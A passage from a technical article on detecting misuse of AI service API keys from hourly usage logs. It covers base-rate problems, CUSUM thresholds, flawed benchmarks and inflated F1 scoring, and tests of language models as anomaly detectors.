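The overlap between a new detector's findings and those of existing alarms gives a rough estimate of how many thefts both missed. Suppose the old alarms found eight thefts, the new detector found ten, and six were the same. If the two work independently, the estimated total is 8 × 10 / 6, or about 13. Together they found 12, so both missed about one. But if both look only for high volume, they will miss the same low-volume thefts, and the true total could be much larger.

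Staff can also review a random sample of keys that raised no alarms, but this is a weak check. If they examine 300 of these keys and find no misuse, up to 1% of all keys without alarms could still be compromised, or about 100 in 10,000.

A passed test expires when the conditions behind it change. An operator could repeat it every three months and also after any of these events:

- a new model, price or rate limit
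- a change in what a log field means
- the arrival or departure of a customer large enough to shift the averages
- a new baseline or threshold, or an update to a pretrained forecasting model
- more than about 46 false alarms in a month, where the budget is 30

(If false alarms are independent, random variation would produce that many in a month only about once in several hundred.)

### Why most alarms can be false

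Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' theorem to this problem. Let p be the share of events that are misuse, d the probability that misuse raises an alarm, and f the probability that a harmless event does. The share of alarms that are real is

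pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Axelsson imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The fraction of records that come from intrusions, p, is therefore 0.00002. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and only one harmless record in 100,000 raises an alarm, about a third of alarms are false. If one harmless record in 1,000 raises an alarm, only about 2% of alarms are real.

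For the 10,000 keys, a fixed limit of three standard deviations produces about 27 false alarms an hour, or about 4,500 a week. If ten keys are compromised and the detector catches them all, about 0.2% of alarms are real. The false alarms would involve about 3,650 different keys, more than a third of the customers.

A stricter rule helps far more than a better detection rate could. The CUSUM with a threshold of 11.2 produces seven false alarms a week. If each of the ten thieves adds 158 requests an hour, it catches nearly all of them, and about 59% of alarms are real. If each adds only 32, it catches about 1% of them in a week, and less than 2% of alarms are real. The share of alarms that are real therefore depends on how much the thieves take as well as how many there are.

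A second signal can also reduce false alarms. Suppose requests from an unfamiliar network appear on 80% of compromised keys. The table shows how a week's alarms from the fixed limit of three change if staff investigate only keys with both signals.

| How often the second signal accompanies a false alarm | False alarms left | Real alarms left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second signal in use | 4,536 | 10 | 0.2% |
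| 1%, the same as on any honest key | 45 | 8 | 15% |
| 5% | 227 | 8 | 3% |
| 20% | 907 | 8 | 0.9% |

In the second row, the signals are independent among honest keys, so the unfamiliar network is 80 times as common on compromised keys as among the false alarms. In the last row, the signals are correlated among honest keys, and the unfamiliar network is only four times as common. This correlation arises when an honest event causes both signals, such as a customer opening a foreign office. It can also increase when the operator raises the threshold. Most false alarms at a low threshold are random noise unrelated to the network, but launches and expansions cause a larger share of those at a high threshold.

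Staff also become careless when few alarms are real. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but cites studies of people who run power stations and factories. These suggest that most people would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. Attackers can exploit this by acting at busy times, when staff are used to false alarms.

High accuracy on the keys a detector doesn't flag is weak evidence that it works, because few keys are compromised. If ten of 10,000 keys are compromised, a detector that never raises an alarm is still right about 99.9% of them.

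### Why published scores mislead

Benchmarks, which are shared datasets with labelled anomalies, might seem to offer a shortcut. Wu and Keogh argued that the most popular ones were too flawed to compare detectors. They named four problems:

- **Triviality.** A single line of code solved 316 of the 367 series in a benchmark from Yahoo. (They searched for suitable settings for each series, so this shows that the anomalies were obvious, not that one rule would find them all.)
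- **Too many anomalies.** In some spacecraft data from NASA, more than half of the test period was one long anomaly.
- **Wrong labels.** A series of New York taxi journeys had five labelled anomalies, but at least seven other events were as unusual, including Independence Day. A detector that found those would have lost points.
- **Anomalies near the end.** Many series stop when a machine fails, so a program that always flagged the last value would often be right.

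The usual scoring method made test results even less reliable. Researchers often combine precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of anomalous values detected) into their harmonic mean, called the F1 score. From 2018 many also used point adjustment, which counts every value in an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the rationale that a person who receives one alarm can find the rest of the anomaly. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), point adjustment raised an F1 score from 0.32 to 0.85 without changing the alarms.

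Random alarms can score well under point adjustment. Suppose a year of hourly counts contains one week-long theft, and a program flags 2% of hours at random. The program has a 97% chance of flagging at least one hour of the theft. If it does, point adjustment counts all 168 hours as detected, against about 172 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.66. Without the adjustment, the F1 score is about 0.02. Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 that random anomaly scores could match leading detectors under point adjustment. A stricter variant gives credit only for alarms in the first few time steps of an anomaly, which is closer to what an operator needs.

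Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, introduced TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 checked series from 40 datasets. They compared 40 methods and found that simple statistical ones often beat neural networks. Neural networks did show promise when analysing several series at once, as did pretrained models at detecting isolated spikes. They disagreed with Wu and Keogh, arguing that series with exactly one anomaly are unrealistic and that easy anomalies are worth keeping because some sophisticated methods fail to find them.

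Later work has corrected more of these problems. *TAB* (2025) provides common test conditions for 1,635 univariate series and 29 multivariate datasets. *PaAno* (2026), which learns from short segments of a series, reports the best results on TSB-AD's univariate series without using point adjustment, so simple methods may no longer lead there. But Liu, Lee and Paparrizos warn in *TSB-AutoAD* (2025) that a detector that performs well on one dataset may fail on another.

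Researchers have replaced point adjustment with new measures. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether random detectors could score well on those too. The table gives the share of 250 series on which a random detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors.

| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms for being near an anomaly | 11% | 60% | 98% |
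| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% |

The last two measures both allow for slightly mistimed alarms. VUS-ROC compares the share of anomalous values detected with the share of normal values flagged, while VUS-PR replaces the latter with precision, the share of alarms that are real. Precision is hard to inflate by luck because a random detector's alarms are real only as often as anomalies occur, here about 0.3% of the time. Precision also reflects the base-rate problem. The fixed limit of three standard deviations flags only 0.27% of normal hours, but just 0.2% of its alarms are real.

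Lyu's result matters to anyone reading a vendor's score, because developers who train a model many times may publish only the best run. However, the work is a single-author preprint, and random detectors would have had a harder time matching stronger real ones. A score should also be compared with chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) subtracts a random detector's expected score from the detector's score, then divides the difference by the largest possible gain over random. In Lyu's tests, a typical random attempt scored 0.60 on VUS-ROC. If that is the expected score, a detector that scores 0.80 achieves only half the possible improvement.

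### Language models as detectors

A language model can look for anomalies without being trained on a particular series, which would suit an operator with thousands of new keys. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, on spacecraft data. The models' best average F1 score was 0.61, when DeepSeek-V3 forecast the next values and a program flagged large errors. A conventional detector trained on the spacecraft's normal data scored 0.72.

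But half of the test data was anomalous, so a program that flagged every value would have had 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of 0.67. On average, the better language model scored lower than that, and the trained detector scored only slightly higher. On single series, both language models reached 0.71, and the trained detector only 0.32. With several related series, normal fluctuations often caused the language models to make errors, while the trained detector scored above 0.9.

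The researchers also tried Qwen3 on a real satellite fault from July 2022. It raised an alarm when the fault began, but it also raised two false alarms in the 1,000 seconds before. Adding an example of normal data to the prompt eliminated both false alarms. One incident is not enough to establish a false-alarm rate, and newer models may do better.

Zhang and Jain's results look much stronger, but they mainly measure how consistently language models judge the same plots. Zhang and Jain showed three models plots of weekly stock data for 10,000 products and an explanation of what the business regards as a problem. The models' F1 scores were between 93% and 96%. However, language models had also produced the test labels from the same plots and instructions, with experts reviewing samples. The labelling process accepted a label only if the models agreed, which probably removed some borderline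 cases.

The models sometimes gave different answers when run again, and the fastest took about 80 minutes to check all 10,000 series. An operator with 10,000 keys would need to run several copies of the model to keep up with hourly data. Zhang and Jain instead used language models to write explicit rules, which scored 92% and took about four seconds.

An operator could also use a language model to review only the keys flagged by a rule that takes less compute. But if the model sees the same counts as the rule, its output is not independent evidence. Combining different types of data helps, but reported gains can be small. Tang and colleagues combine three types with a language model and report F1 improvements of 3.1%, 1.4% and 0.9% on three datasets. Readers can judge differences of that size only if they know how much the score varies between runs.

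### What a report on a detector should state

No public dataset of AI usage logs with labelled misuse appears to exist. The year-long trace from Nixon and colleagues has no field that marks misuse. Some other public traces, such as Mooncake (one hour) and Qwen-Bailian (two hours), are too short even for a daily baseline. Providers have private records of accounts they have banned, but these include only misuse that somebody noticed, so a detector tested on them may look better than it is.

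So an outsider usually can't repeat the test and has to judge a detector from its operator's report. The examples below describe an invented test on the 10,000 keys.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Data and dates | Hourly requests per key; eight weeks to fit, four to set the threshold, eight to test |
| Unusual periods in the test | One model launch, no major holiday |
| Assumptions and checks | Daily and weekly patterns removed; remaining correlation between neighbouring hours is 0.1 |
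| Alarm rule | CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 11.2, unchanged during the test |
| False alarms | 61 in 13.4 million hourly counts, 22 of them in launch week |
| Detection | 58% of 400 week-long rises of 79 requests an hour, and 0.1% of changes of size zero |
| Delay | Median of five days, counting missed changes as longer than a week |
| Outcomes of live alarms | In four weeks, 3 thefts, 2 faults, 21 launches or growth, 6 unresolved |
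| Comparison | The same tests on a fixed limit and on random alarms; one run of each |
| Exposure | Up to 21,000 stolen requests per key in 30 days, by calculation |
| Who ran the test | A team that did not build the detector |
| Next test | Within three months, or after a launch or a change to the logs |
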